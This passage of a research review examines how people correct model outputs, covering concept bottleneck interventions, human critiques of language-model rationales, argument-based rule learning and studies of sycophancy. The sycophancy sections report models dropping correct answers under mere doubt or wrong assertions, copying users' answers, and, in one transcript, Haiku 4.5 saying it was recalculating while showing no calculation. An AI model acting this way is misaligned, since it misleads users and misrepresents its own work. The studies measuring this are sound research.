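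A person could easily stop there, because these models usually treat a concept as present if its value is above 0.5, so the striped chest would already look right. In the experiments that Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) report in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, people could only switch a concept to its opposite. They couldn't strengthen one that the model had detected correctly but weakly.

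*A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (Shin, Jo and colleagues, 2023) reports that an informed choice of which concepts to correct can reduce label errors more than tenfold compared with the usual method, for the same number of corrections. A person who corrects whatever looks wrong may choose quite different concepts.

Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, prove that true corrections can increase a model's average error, not just its error on one photo as in the example. They mainly study models with an extra channel, which carries information that the named concepts leave out and which people can't correct. The second part of the model learns to combine this channel with the concept values, including their usual mistakes. Correcting a concept while the channel stays the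 same can then replace old errors with new ones.

They also trained models of this kind on bird photos, using 80 different sets of 50 concepts, and a program inserted the true values one at a time in 512 random orders. In the ordinary version, correcting all 50 concepts increased the average loss. A second version had extra training to do well when every concept was correct, and correcting all 50 slightly reduced its loss. But in 91.2% of the orders, the loss was at some point higher than before any correction. Adding a training penalty for each harmful step reduced this to 51.4%. The increases were small, and loss doesn't measure how many labels became wrong.

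Models without an extra channel can have a similar problem. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) notes that a concept's value can carry more information than its name suggests. For instance, the difference between 0.6 and 0.7 for "striped chest" might help distinguish two species, and a person who sets the value to 1 removes that information. Concepts can also depend on each other. If a blackjack player raises the slider for a dealer's ten without lowering the one for a nine, the model has to suggest a move for a card marked as both a nine and a ten.

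### Why better concepts didn't produce better labels

Furby and colleagues explain their results differently. They think people and models rely on different concepts, so a person may correct a concept that matters to them but has little effect on the model's label. Only 14 of the doctors' 93 changes and 29 of the players' 243 affected the label. On the images where doctors used the sliders, the model's label matched their diagnosis 65.6% of the time both before and after the changes.

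This explanation fits the doctors' results, where accuracy stayed about level. It doesn't fit the accurate blackjack model so well, because correcting a concept that has little effect on the label can't lower accuracy much either. The model also can't have been weighting the concepts badly for the task, since it chose the right move 98.9% of the time when nearly all its concepts were right. Canceling errors are an unlikely cause too, because the model made so few errors.

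It's more likely that most of the changes to that model weren't corrections. Furby and colleagues classed a change as an error correction if the person moved a concept only once in that case, to a value close to 0 or 1, and the rest as adjustments or exploration. Only 11 of the 84 changes to the accurate model counted as error corrections. Players seem to have been checking what the model would suggest for other hands, and the right move for another hand is often wrong for the real one.

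Canceling errors are more plausible in the expert study. That model got almost 9% of its concepts wrong on test images, or about two of the 22 per image. Doctors changed an average of 2.5 concepts on the images where they used the sliders, so they could easily have fixed one error and missed another. To check for canceling errors, researchers would need to insert the remaining true values and recompute the label. If errors had been canceling, a label that went wrong after a partial correction should become right again, but if the model weighs the concepts badly, the label could stay wrong.

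### What a small study leaves open

The doctors changed concepts on only about 32 of their 120 images, and each group of blackjack players had 13 people. The results for large numbers of changes come from only a few cases. The decline also doesn't show that one more correction would have made a given prediction worse, since people may have made more changes in cases that were already confusing.

The tasks were also unusual, because the doctors had one photo per patient and no medical history, and they chose between two conditions that the researchers had picked for their clear visual differences. The study had no comparison group of doctors who worked without the model, or without sliders. Even the gains in concept accuracy are somewhat uncertain, because *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) lists the study's dataset among those with noisy labels and subjective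 concepts. A doctor who disagreed with the recorded value may sometimes have been right.

Bogani and colleagues ran a much larger test, with 705 people and only six concepts, which people switched on or off instead of adjusting with sliders. Participants sorted emails into fraudulent and legitimate in one study and told two species of sparrow apart in the other. The researchers chose the items so that the model was right on eight out of ten, and assigned people to four kinds of help, mostly at random.

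| Help from the model | Emails sorted correctly | Sparrows identified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Label | 81% | 79% |
| Label and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Label and concepts that people could change | 83% | 83% |

People who could change the concepts were at most one point more accurate than people who could only see them. About a third of those who could change the concepts never did. With that third excluded, accuracy on the sparrows was 86%, significantly better than with the label alone. Bogani and colleagues acknowledge that the people who changed concepts may have been more motivated, but doubt that motivation fully explains the result, because excluding people who never made changes had no comparable effect for emails.

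Participants were more likely to change wrong values than right ones. With sparrows, they changed 33% of the wrong values and 5% of the right ones. With emails, where the concepts were vaguer ("operational tone", for example), they changed 22% and 9%. Because switching a value always turns wrong into right or right into wrong, these percentages are also the correction and harm rates for the concepts. Keeping every change would improve the concepts' overall accuracy only if fewer than about 87% of the values were right to begin with for sparrows, or about 71% for emails.

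The effect on the label would also depend on how strongly the model responds to its concepts. In simulations, *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) found that the models that gained most from right corrections also lost most from wrong ones. Bogani and colleagues report how accurate people's final answers were, but not how accurate the recomputed labels were, so participants could have learned something from a changed label without adopting it, or ignored a correct one.

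## Objecting in words to a language model's reasoning

The doctors and blackjack players in the last section could only move sliders for concepts that the model already used. A language model writes its explanation in prose, so a person can dispute any part of it and say what is wrong. In its next answer, the model may accept a bad objection or fail to use a good one. Researchers call the first failure sycophancy, which means giving way to a user without good reason.

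### Human criticism of wrong answers

In *What if you said that differently?*, Malaviya, Lee and colleagues (2023) collected more than a thousand written criticisms from people and measured how often the criticisms led OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to the right answer. That model is long out of date, so the results are not a guide to current systems.

To answer questions about a passage, the model first read the passage and wrote a rationale, then answered using only the question and the rationale, so a mistake in the rationale would usually carry over into the answer. Some questions tested general reading comprehension, and others were about medical research.

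The researchers compared five formats for the rationale. In one passage, a "grieving goddess" revives a young man called Eshmun, and an earlier sentence identifies her as Astarte. The table describes how each format would apply to a question about who revived him, and gives the share of wrong answers that became right after criticism.

| Format | What the rationale contains | General questions repaired | Medical questions repaired |
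|---|---|---|---|
| Marked-up quotations | Sentences from the passage with vague phrases spelled out, such as "the grieving goddess [Astarte]" | 29.7% | 15.0% |
| Annotated report | Short quotations, each followed by an inference in free text | 38.3% | 20.4% |
| Procedure | A plan made of fixed operations, such as extracting sentences or working out whom a phrase refers to | 38.6% | 8.7% |
| Subquestions | Smaller questions and their answers | 36.5% | 14.3% |
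| Decision tree | Yes-or-no questions, including the branches that don't apply | 37.5% | 17.1% |

To get these figures, the researchers chose 98 general and 111 medical questions that the model had answered wrongly in all five formats. Online workers criticized all five rationales for each question, producing 490 general and 555 medical critiques. Those who read the medical rationales had to work in healthcare. For each rationale, a worker located the error, named its type, described it and suggested a fix. The workers steered the model toward a known answer but couldn't state it. For example, when one rationale named a diplomat instead of his parent, a worker told the model to check the preceding sentences to find out whose son he was. The model then rewrote the rationale and answered again.

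The model often followed the criticism but still got the answer wrong. For medical rationales made of quotations, 71% of the rewritten versions incorporated the criticism, but only 15% of the answers became correct. Format mattered most on the medical questions, where the annotated report did better than the other formats and the procedure did worse. The researchers suggest that a point such as "this study had no control group" fits easily into free text but not into a plan with fixed operations. Workers found the quotations easiest to criticize, but that didn't make their criticism more effective.

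Every question began with a wrong answer, so nobody had to decide whether the model was wrong, and the experiment measures the correction rate but not how often criticism spoils right answers. With the annotated report, the model had originally answered 60% of all the general questions and 70% of the medical ones correctly. If the correction rates in the table held for all its errors, then by the break-even rule, criticizing every answer would raise accuracy only if it spoiled fewer than about 25% of the right answers on general questions, or 9% on medical ones. The real limits may be higher, because questions that the model got wrong in all five formats were probably harder to correct than its other errors.

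### Editing the reasoning directly

A model may acknowledge a mistake that a user points out and then repeat it. In *Deep Interaction*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) suggest letting the user edit the model's reasoning directly. Their system highlights the edited part, trims the steps before it and masks the numbers in those steps. It also removes most of the later steps, because they may depend on the mistake. A second model turns the result into a short prompt, which the first model uses to answer the question again.

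On a collection of difficult science and math questions, the model got 54.2% right on its own. One round of correction by conversation raised this to 65.2%, and one round of editing raised it to 74.9%. Conversation therefore fixed about 24% of the errors, and editing about 45%. On questions from Chinese university entrance exams, conversation fixed about 40% and editing about 59%. The gap narrowed with more rounds. After four rounds on the first collection, the model got 80.4% right with conversation and 86.7% with editing.

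Most of the objections came from a program that simulated a user and had the reference solutions. Zhou and colleagues compared this program with students on 200 problems that the model had failed. The model got 150 right within four rounds of the program's objections and 172 with the students', so the program doesn't seem to have exaggerated what well-trained people can do when they know the answer is wrong.

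Some of the editing system's gain over conversation could come from starting again with the model's earlier mistakes removed, since the model could still see them in the conversations. The scores also couldn't fall, because a problem counted as solved if the model got it right in any round up to that point, in either of two attempts, so they don't measure harm here either. Zhou and colleagues warn that a model may follow a wrong edit and then write a justification for it.

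Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) offer some evidence in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* that a wrong step in a model's reasoning does not always lead to a wrong answer. They took correct written reasoning from nine open-weight models and changed it at five points between 10% and 90% of the way through. Some changes added a faulty step or an invented mathematical fact. Each model then continued from the altered text eight times. In most cases it still reached the right answer in a majority of attempts, although early changes did more damage and smaller models recovered less often.

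Recovery seemed to depend on short phrases of doubt, such as "wait" or "let me check". When the researchers paraphrased the reasoning without changing its content, these phrases became rarer and accuracy fell. However, the faulty steps looked like the model's own work, and nothing marked them as important. A model may be less likely to override an edit that comes from a user, especially if the edited text is highlighted, as in Zhou and colleagues' system.

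### Doubt without a reason

Many objections only ask a question such as "Are you sure?", without making any criticism. This gives the model no information about the subject, but may prompt it to check its work.

Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, measured both the correction rate and the harm rate. Four small open models answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU (exam questions on many subjects) and ARC-Challenge (school science) by picking a letter without writing any reasoning. A script then replied, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The model could write up to a set number of tokens (words or parts of words) before picking again. The last two columns of the table give the ratios needed to apply the break-even rule to some of Lee's results. Accuracy rises when the first ratio exceeds the second.

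| Model and questions | Longest reply | Accuracy before | Change in points | Correction rate | Harm rate | Correction ÷ harm | Ratio needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU | 96 tokens | 65.8% | −1.3 | 12.3% | 8.4% | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU | 1,024 tokens | 66.0% | +5.7 | 43.2% | 13.6% | 3.2 | 1.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 96 tokens | 70.2% | −2.6 | 21.8% | 13.0% | 1.7 | 2.4 |
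| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 1,024 tokens | 70.5% | +3.8 | 43.1% | 12.6% | 3.4 | 2.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, ARC | 96 tokens | 85.9% | −0.1 | 21.3% | 3.6% | 5.9 | 6.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, ARC | 1,024 tokens | 85.9% | +3.9 | 49.6% | 3.6% | 13.8 | 6.1 |
| OLMo-2-7B, ARC | 1,024 tokens | 76.6% | −1.2 | 36.8% | 12.8% | 2.9 | 3.3 |

With longer replies, the Qwen models corrected far more errors, while the harm rate stayed about the same or rose by a few points. All three of their gains were statistically significant. Of the small losses in the table, only Qwen3-8B's was statistically significant.

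These results don't show that the challenge caused the gains. The models gave their first answers without any reasoning and their second answers after up to 1,024 tokens of it, and reasoning might have raised accuracy by itself. Lee would have needed to give the models the same space to reason after a neutral request, such as "Work through the question and answer again", but the results include no such control. If the neutral request corrected as many errors and turned fewer right answers wrong, expressing doubt would have done only harm.

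The comparison between short and long replies doesn't have this problem, because both used the same questions, first answers and challenge. A test of sycophancy that cuts replies short can miss most of the corrections, and may even reach the opposite conclusion. At 256 tokens, 83% of Qwen3-4B's replies were unfinished.

### Why doubt did so much damage on trivia

The results in *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) look almost like the reverse of Lee's. Tran asked the model Qwen2.5-7B 200 trivia questions and recorded how different follow-up messages changed its answers. It first got 119 right and 81 wrong. After a message that amounted to "I think that's wrong", 71 of the right answers became wrong and only 12 of the wrong ones became right, so accuracy fell from 59.5% to 30%.

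| Follow-up message | Correction rate | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| "Again, briefly" | 5% | 10% |
| Doubt with no alternative answer | 15% | 60% |
| The right answer | 70% | 8% |
| The right answer, plus a statement that the model was wrong | 80% | 13% |
| A wrong answer | 1% | 65% |
| A wrong answer, plus a statement that the model was wrong | 0% | 25% |

Unlike Lee, Tran included neutral requests to answer again. A longer version of this request, which told the model not to change its answer unless it was sure, corrected none of the wrong answers and made only 4% of the right answers wrong. Most of the damage in the second row must therefore come from expressing doubt rather than from asking for a second attempt.

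Tran's results differ from Lee's for at least three likely reasons. One is that Tran's models gave brief answers, which left them no room to work anything out, whereas Lee found clear gains only with long replies.

The form of the question also matters, because a model that drops a wrong answer to a four-option question has three options left, one of which is right. Switching at random would therefore correct up to a third of its errors. With an open question, the model has to produce the right name. Random switching can't fully explain Qwen3-4B's 43% correction rate, but a model that switched to its second-ranked option could do better than chance without much reasoning.

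Finally, reasoning is more useful on some subjects than others. A model can recalculate a physics answer, but if it doesn't know who painted a picture, more thought may not help. But Tran's results on grade-school math suggest that this isn't the main reason. Those problems can be worked out step by step, yet when the models again had to answer briefly, asking again corrected only 14 of 188 wrong answers. The comparison is imperfect because the request was neutral rather than doubtful. A better test would use the same model and questions, and try every combination of short or long replies with doubtful or neutral requests.

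### Supplying an answer

An objection that includes an answer has a far greater effect than doubt alone. In Tran's experiment, stating the right answer corrected 70% of the model's errors, even without telling the model that it was wrong. In the table, stating the right answer also appears to do a little harm. For the version that also told the model it was wrong, Tran attributes most of this apparent harm to errors in the automatic scoring.

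Tran also tried to repair the 81 errors without supplying an answer. Asking repeatedly fixed two of them by the fifth turn. Neither starting a new chat nor letting the model abstain fixed any. Stating the right answer fixed between 75% and 95%, depending on the wording.

But the model accepted wrong answers almost as readily as right ones. It often copied the user's words exactly, so there is little evidence that it checked the objection against information from its training. In an exchange like this, accuracy afterward depends mainly on whether the user is right. Oddly, the model was less likely to accept a wrong answer when the user also told it that it had made a mistake, and Tran's results don't explain why.

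When a question has only two possible answers, doubting an answer is close to supplying one, because rejecting either answer implies the other. Jittham (2026), in *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models*, asked six older models whether 200 hotel reviews were genuine or invented. The prompt "Are you sure? Please reconsider your answer" changed between 4% and 11% of the answers, depending on the model. A scripted reply that told the model it was wrong and asserted the opposite changed between 15.5% and 34%. The explicit assertion therefore had an effect, even though the model could have inferred the opposite answer from being told it was wrong.

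Jittham reports that these assertions lowered average accuracy by 6.3 points. The paper also says that 19.4% of all answers went from right to wrong and 6.1% from wrong to right, which would mean a fall of about 13 points, not 6.3. By either figure, the assertions spoiled more answers than they corrected. The experiment used only extra turns of conversation, without the tools and planning that AI agents have, although Jittham presents it as a test of agents.

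### Arguments and evidence for an answer

A person who objects to a model's reasoning usually offers reasons of their own. *Who Flips?* (Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues, 2026) measured how well a model's right answer withstands a plausible argument for a wrong one. Each of seven models wrote arguments of one to ten sentences for the wrong options on 2,052 MMLU questions. The same model then answered each question in a new session. If it was right, the researchers showed it one of its own arguments without saying where it came from, and asked again.

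The harm rate, the share of right answers a model dropped, was 17.5% for the steadiest model, Qwen3.5-35B, 23.4% for GPT-5.1, and 97.3% for the small Llama-3.1-8B, which had the highest rate. The researchers had switched off the models' reasoning modes, so the rates may be lower in normal use, where a model can examine an argument at length before replying.

Longer arguments were hardly more persuasive overall. The average harm rate was 48.4% for one sentence and 50.2% for ten, although for two of the smaller Qwen models it was about ten points higher with the longest arguments. The small overall difference fits Tran's finding that much of an argument's effect comes from naming an answer. Telling the models that they had written the arguments themselves in an earlier session raised the average harm rate by another seven points.

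The researchers tested only right answers, so the experiment can't show how many errors a good argument would correct. But for GPT-5.1, the break-even rule gives a clear result without that figure. The model had answered at least 89% of the questions correctly, so its right answers outnumbered its errors by more than eight to one. If someone made a plausible but wrong argument against every right answer and a good argument against every wrong one, accuracy would fall even if the good arguments always worked.

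Evidence has a similar effect to argument. Tran gave four models a sentence retrieved from documents about each trivia question they had repeatedly got wrong. The models corrected 90 of 111 errors when the most relevant sentence contained the right answer, but only 20 of 330 when it didn't. Sentences without the answer also turned as many as 70% of a model's right answers into wrong ones. A user who quotes a real source that doesn't settle the question could therefore lead a model to replace a correct answer with a wrong one.

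None of these scripts gave a sound reason while leaving the model to find the answer. Malaviya and colleagues' workers gave such reasons but couldn't state the answer, and their criticism repaired 9% to 39% of errors, roughly between Tran's rates for doubt alone and for a stated answer. The models and questions were too different for a direct comparison, but the figures suggest that an older model made some use of human reasons without simply copying an answer.

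### How a flip rate hides corrections

Studies of sycophancy often report a flip rate, the share of answers that a model changes after an objection. Suppose two models each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly and change 20 answers when challenged, so both have a flip rate of 20%. The first fixes 18 errors and spoils 2 right answers, so its score rises to 76. The second fixes 2 errors and spoils 18 right answers, so its score falls to 44.

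Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, found real models that differ in much this way. They replayed conversations with eleven commercial models, including several of the most capable available. They also ran an otherwise identical copy of each conversation without the objection, so they could subtract the changes that would have happened anyway. On the hardest versions of one task, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 changed as many as 26% of its answers without any objection. A plain flip rate would have counted these changes as sycophancy.

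That arithmetic task required tracking two counters through many rounds of a simple program and determining whether one of them ended above a threshold. Huang and Zhang ran it on six of the models, and Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, both made by Anthropic, responded to objections in opposite ways.

Sonnet 4.6 often responded to polite objections by recalculating. It showed numerical work in 15% of its replies when there was no objection, and in 70% to 91% under four of the six polite objections. Between 85% and 94% of the replies that showed work ended with the right answer. The model dropped wrong answers more often than right ones, by 65 percentage points after a mild expression of doubt and by 51 points after an objection that asserted the opposite answer with fair confidence.

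Haiku 4.5 mostly adopted the user's answer. When the script asserted the opposite answer, the model changed its answer in 98% of the replies that showed no calculation. It dropped right answers about 16 points more often than wrong ones. The same objections helped Sonnet 4.6 by prompting it to check its answer, even when the user was wrong.

The wording of the objection also changes which models look sycophantic. Huang and Zhang used 240 short moral dilemmas to compare objections that asserted the opposite verdict with objections that only expressed doubt. Across the ten models compared, susceptibility to one type of objection was almost uncorrelated with susceptibility to the other. GPT-5 mini changed its verdict 38 percentage points more often than in the control after a fairly confident opposing opinion, but only 5 points more often after mild doubt. For Haiku 4.5, the increases were 13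 and 22 points. Huang and Zhang didn't treat the dilemmas' consensus verdicts as the truth, so they didn't score the changes as corrections or errors.

### The cost of making a model stubborn

A developer who makes a model less willing to change its answers may lower both its harm rate and its correction rate. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) tested this with factual questions that contained a suggested answer. The suggestion came from the user or from a source described as trustworthy, such as a textbook. Half were questions the model had initially got wrong, and for these the suggestion was right.

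Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5, so by the usual measure Opus 5 is much less sycophantic. But it also adopted only 27% of the suggestions from trustworthy sources, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5. Prompts that warned models against sycophancy lowered both rates, even though the prompts mentioned only the user.

Lee found the same pattern when altering Qwen3-4B's internal activity. The change could stop the model from dropping right answers when challenged, but the model then corrected its wrong answers only 1.5% of the time, down from 13.8%. Lee tested this with answers given without reasoning, and the link between the two behaviors appeared to weaken when the models could write full replies. Letting a model reason in its reply may therefore be a better way to protect right answers than making it resist objections in general.

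Shapira and colleagues consider a change justified if the support available at the time warranted it, because a model doesn't know the right answer in advance. This standard differs from the correction and harm rates in this report. Under it, a model that accepts an unsupported guess has been sycophantic even if the guess turns out to be right. That is a sensible way to judge the model's reasoning, but measuring whether objections improve predictions requires counting lucky corrections as well as justified ones.

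### Whether written reasoning is worth correcting

Written reasoning may not describe how the model reached its answer. Malaviya and colleagues cite several studies that found such mismatches, which is why they made their model answer from the rationale alone. In ordinary conversation, the answer doesn't have to follow from the written reasoning, and replies to objections show the same mismatch. When Lee challenged OLMo-2-7B's answers to exam questions, the model began 80% of its full replies with a concession to the user but dropped only about 20% of its right answers. In one of Huang and Zhang's transcripts, Haiku 4.5 wrote that it was recalculating, showed no calculation and gave a new wrong figure.

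An objection to unfaithful reasoning can still work, because the model rereads the written text before it replies. Huang and Zhang demonstrated this by replacing Sonnet 4.6's earlier answers on 21 versions of the arithmetic task with text they had written. Objections raised the rate at which the model dropped a right answer by only 4 to 6 points when the text included the full calculation, compared with 17 to 32 points when it gave just the final value and the verdict. A calculation with a planted mistake also made the model less likely to drop a wrong answer, at least when the objection expressed doubt, although the model still found and corrected many of these mistakes. When the researchers repeated the test on new problems, the effect of a full calculation on right answers was uncertain.

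Correcting a bad step can therefore remove something that would keep the model on a wrong answer, whether or not the step produced that answer. But the correction doesn't guarantee a better answer. Von Recum and colleagues' models often reached the same answer after a step had changed, and Malaviya and colleagues' model often accepted a criticism without correcting its answer.

### What scripts leave out

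Of the objections described above, only Malaviya and colleagues' criticisms and those in Zhou and colleagues' small student comparison came from people. Scripts or other language models produced the rest. An earlier paper, *Improving Neural Model Performance through Natural Language Feedback on Their Explanations* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2021), also describes its method as human feedback, but a set of rules generated the comments, which pointed out repeated entries in a diagram of causes and effects. On one dataset, adding the uncorrected diagrams raised a classifier's accuracy from 78.3% to 78.8%, and adding the corrected ones raised it to 79.5%.

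Scripts make it possible to repeat exactly the same objection thousands of times. The trouble is that they usually object to every answer, or to every right answer, whereas a person might object mostly to wrong ones. We can extend the break-even rule to allow for this. Suppose a person objects to a share *w* of the wrong answers and a share *c* of the right ones. If *a* is the model's original accuracy and *r* and *h* are the correction and harm rates once someone objects, accuracy rises when

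*w* / *c* > *ah* / ((1 − *a*)*r*)

The right-hand side is how many times more often a person would need to object to wrong answers than to right ones. The table gives it for four of the cases above.

| Objection | Ratio needed |
|---|---|
| Doubt alone, brief trivia answers (Tran) | 5.9 |
| A stated answer, brief trivia answers (Tran) | 1.4 |
| Doubt alone, Qwen3-4B on MMLU, 96 tokens (Lee) | 1.3 |
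| Doubt alone, Qwen3-4B on MMLU, 1,024 tokens (Lee) | 0.6 |

The second row optimistically assumes that the person always supplies the right answer when the model is wrong. In the last row, doubt helps even if the person questions right answers somewhat more often than wrong ones. But Lee's study lacked a control for the extra reasoning, so the improvement may come from that reasoning rather than from the doubt.

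None of these experiments measured how selective people are when they read a language model's reasoning. In Bogani and colleagues' study of concepts, participants were 6.6 times as likely to change a wrong value as a right one for sparrows, but only about 2.4 times as likely for emails. If people doubted trivia answers as selectively as participants corrected the sparrow values, their objections would barely improve Tran's model, and at the email ratio they would make it worse. This comparison also assumes that the answers people doubt are typical. People may be most likely to doubt answers to hard questions, where a model is likely to be less certain and easier to sway in either direction.

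Real objections also mix types that are kept separate in the scripted ones. Someone may correctly identify a faulty step and then suggest a wrong answer, or repeat a mistaken complaint until the model agrees. To measure the effect of real objections, researchers would need to let people read a model's reasoning and object however they liked, without telling them whether its answer was right. They would then compare the new answers with those the same model gives after a neutral request, when allowed the same amount of reasoning.

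## Systems designed to exchange arguments with a person

Some researchers have built systems that treat a person's argument as a defined input, with rules about its form and about which part of the prediction it affects. Ordinary chat sets no such rules in advance. When an argument is doubtful, one of the three designs in this section tests it against training data, another has a language model score how well the person argued, and the third applies it as given.

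### Explaining a refused loan to a rule learner

Možina, Žabkar and Bratko (2007), in *Argument based machine learning*, introduced a method in which an expert explains why particular training examples have the labels they do. The expert might say that a woman received credit because she has a regular job, or that she received it despite not being rich. Either statement applies only to her case. Experts can usually explain a single decision, though they often struggle to state rules that hold for everyone.

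Možina's doctoral thesis, *Argumentirano strojno učenje* (2009), develops the method with CN2, a program that learns if-then rules from examples. Once an expert has explained an example, at least one rule covering it must contain the reasons that followed "because", and that rule can't rely on the reasons that followed "despite". The program may add other conditions, which it chooses by how well the rule then fits the data.

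Few experts would explain hundreds of examples, so Možina, Guid and colleagues (2008), in *Fighting Knowledge Acquisition Bottleneck with Argument Based Machine Learning*, describe a loop that picks out the most useful ones:

1. The program learns a set of rules and finds the example that it predicts worst when that example is left out of training.
2. The expert explains the example's label, and the researchers translate the explanation into features the program can use.
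3. The program relearns its rules and looks for a counterexample, which is an example with a different label that the new argument has made it predict less well.
4. The expert says what distinguishes the two examples, and the researchers add this to the argument.
5. When the program finds no more counterexamples, it goes back to step 1.

Možina tried the method on the records of 125 people who had applied for credit in Japan. Ordinary CN2, trained on 70% of the records, learned three rules for refusing credit and correctly classified 76% of the remaining applicants.

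Suppose an 18-year-old man with a job and 40 in the bank wants to buy something in 12 monthly payments of 5, and the lender refuses. None of the three rules covers him, so the program wrongly predicts that he will get credit. The expert explains that the lender refused because his savings wouldn't cover the payments, which total 60. CN2 can't discover this reason because its rules only compare single features with fixed values. Možina therefore added a feature called "enough money", which is "no" if a person's savings are less than the monthly payment multiplied by the number of payments. One of the rules the program then learned refuses credit to anyone aged 19 or under who doesn't have enough money.

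After the program received arguments about five applicants, it classified 89% of the test applicants correctly, a gain of about five people in a test set of only 37 or 38. Accuracy on the training data rose only from 84% to 85%. Možina concludes that the original rules had picked up patterns that existed only in the training data.

No expert took part, however. Možina took the arguments from existing rules, which other people had written after talking to staff at a Japanese lender. The comparison also doesn't show how well ordinary CN2 would have done with the "enough money" feature and no arguments.

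### What an argument adds to a new feature

Another of Možina's experiments partly separates the two. The task was to rate the credit history of 5,000 companies, half of them used for training. The arguments again came from rules that experts had already written. Without arguments, the program learned 40 rules and got 95% of the test companies right. The first argument was that one company had a bad rating because it had paid more debts late than on time. This argument needed a new feature, and with it the program got 97% right using 27 rules.

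The second argument was that a company had a good rating because it had paid no debts late. The data already contained this feature, but adding the argument raised accuracy to 99.9% and cut the number of rules to six. The program had missed the pattern because it builds rules one condition at a time. Having no late payments made a good rating more likely only in combination with another condition, so the program had always dropped it before finding the combination. The argument put that condition into the rule from the start.

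In the chess study by Možina and colleagues, real experts supplied the arguments and classified 200 positions by whether Black's bishop was "bad", roughly meaning hemmed in by Black's own pawns. The program started with features from an existing chess program and classified 72% of the test positions correctly. The experts explained that the pawns did not seriously restrict one bishop, so it wasn't bad, and the researchers wrote a feature to measure this. The program then found a counterexample, a bad bishop that also had plenty of room to move. The experts replied that this bishop had more pawns on squares of its own color, some of them in the center, and the researchers added a feature for that too.

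After seven arguments and five new features, the program got 95% right. The experts had also supplied the correct answers, so this figure measures how well the program learned to agree with them. The experts couldn't always put their reasons in a form the program could use. For example, they considered one bishop good because it could join the queen in an attack on the king, but turning that into features would have been too complicated.

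Možina also worked with a physician, Jerneja Videčnik, who had treated 298 patients over 65 for infections. Thirty-four had died, and she gave reasons for 32 of the deaths. Her reasons alone made a classifier with an accuracy only slightly above 40%. Adding them to the rule learner left its accuracy about the same but improved its AUC.

Part of the benefit came from how the program scores its rules. A program that tries thousands of rules will find some that fit by luck, so this one lowers each rule's estimated accuracy according to how many alternatives it searched. One rule predicted death for patients who had few platelets and couldn't move around. Six of the seven patients it covered died, an accuracy of 86%. Without arguments, the program lowered this to 47%. When it started from the physician's point about platelets, it had fewer alternatives to search and lowered the figure only to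 67%.

| Task | Source of the arguments | Test accuracy without arguments | Test accuracy with arguments | New features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer credit | Rules based on talks with a lender's staff | 76% | 89% | Yes |
| Company credit history | Rules written by experts | 95% | 99.9% | Yes |
| Bad bishops | Chess experts | 72% | 95% | Yes |
| Heart disease | Researchers without medical training | 71% | 75% | No |

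The researchers based the heart-disease arguments on what they remembered from school, newspapers and the internet. These arguments gained four points on about 185 test patients, or roughly seven patients, and did not change the AUC. These results suggest that arguments helped most when they supplied a feature that the data lacked.

### Discussing an applicant factor by factor

In the loan experiments, the arguments changed the model. Ma, Zheng and colleagues designed a discussion that can change both a person's decision and the system's prediction (*Towards Human-AI Deliberation*, 2024). The task was to predict whether a US university would admit a graduate applicant. The applicants were synthetic, and a linear model was trained on 70 of them.

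Participants first used sliders to say how much each factor, such as grades or recommendation letters, raised or lowered the applicant's chances. The sliders added up to an overall chance of admission. Participants then saw the model's figures for the same factors. If the two differed by at least 15 percentage points on a factor, the system pointed this out and invited the participant to defend their view or question the model's. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the system's side of the conversation, using facts from the admissions model and its training data, such as how the applicant's grades compared with other people's. Participants could revise their figures at any time, and the system revised its own with a formula:

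new opinion = [(1 − *U*) × *M* + *S* × *P*] / (1 − *U* + *S*)

*M* is the model's opinion on the factor and *P* is the person's. *U* is the model's uncertainty and *S* is the strength of the person's argument, both from 0 to 1. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored the argument on nine criteria, including clarity, logic, evidence and credibility, and the system averaged the scores to get *S*.

Suppose the model estimates that an applicant's grades add 13 points to the chance of admission, and a participant thinks they subtract 5. If the model's uncertainty is 0.2 and the participant's argument scores 0.6, the system's new estimate is about +5.3. With the same uncertainty, a weak argument that scores 0.1 would move the estimate only to +11. With an uncertainty of 0.8, the argument that scored 0.6 would move it to −0.5.

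The system therefore always moves some way toward the person's opinion, unless the argument's score is zero. A fully confident model moves at most halfway. How far it moves depends on how convincing GPT-3.5 Turbo finds the argument, so a wrong argument can sway it if it is well put. The training data often can't show whether the argument is right, either. In a pilot study, about a third of people's statements rested on experience or personal belief instead of anything in the data.

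### Whose predictions improved

The main experiment had 153 online participants, all of whom had been admitted to a US graduate program. Forty-eight used the discussion system, 51 saw the model's predictions with ordinary explanations, and 54 worked alone. Each participant judged four applicants, chosen so that the model was right about only half of them.

| Measure | Discussion | Ordinary explanations |
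|---|---|---|
| Correct final decisions | 59.8% | 52.4% |
| Wrong decisions when the model was wrong | 47% | 65% |
| Wrong decisions when the model was right | 32% | 29% |
| Median time per decision | 236 seconds | 33 seconds |

People who discussed the cases with a model made significantly better decisions than people who saw ordinary explanations, but not significantly better decisions than people who worked alone. The discussion group did better than the explanation group because it rejected wrong advice more often. When the model was right, both groups did about equally well.

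This result depends heavily on the choice of cases, because rejecting advice does little harm when half of it is wrong. The model was right 80% of the time on its full test set. If participants had used right and wrong advice there at the same rates as in the study, the discussion group would have made about 65% of decisions correctly and the explanation group about 64%. Both groups would have done better by accepting every prediction. These figures are rough, because people might well rely more on a better model.

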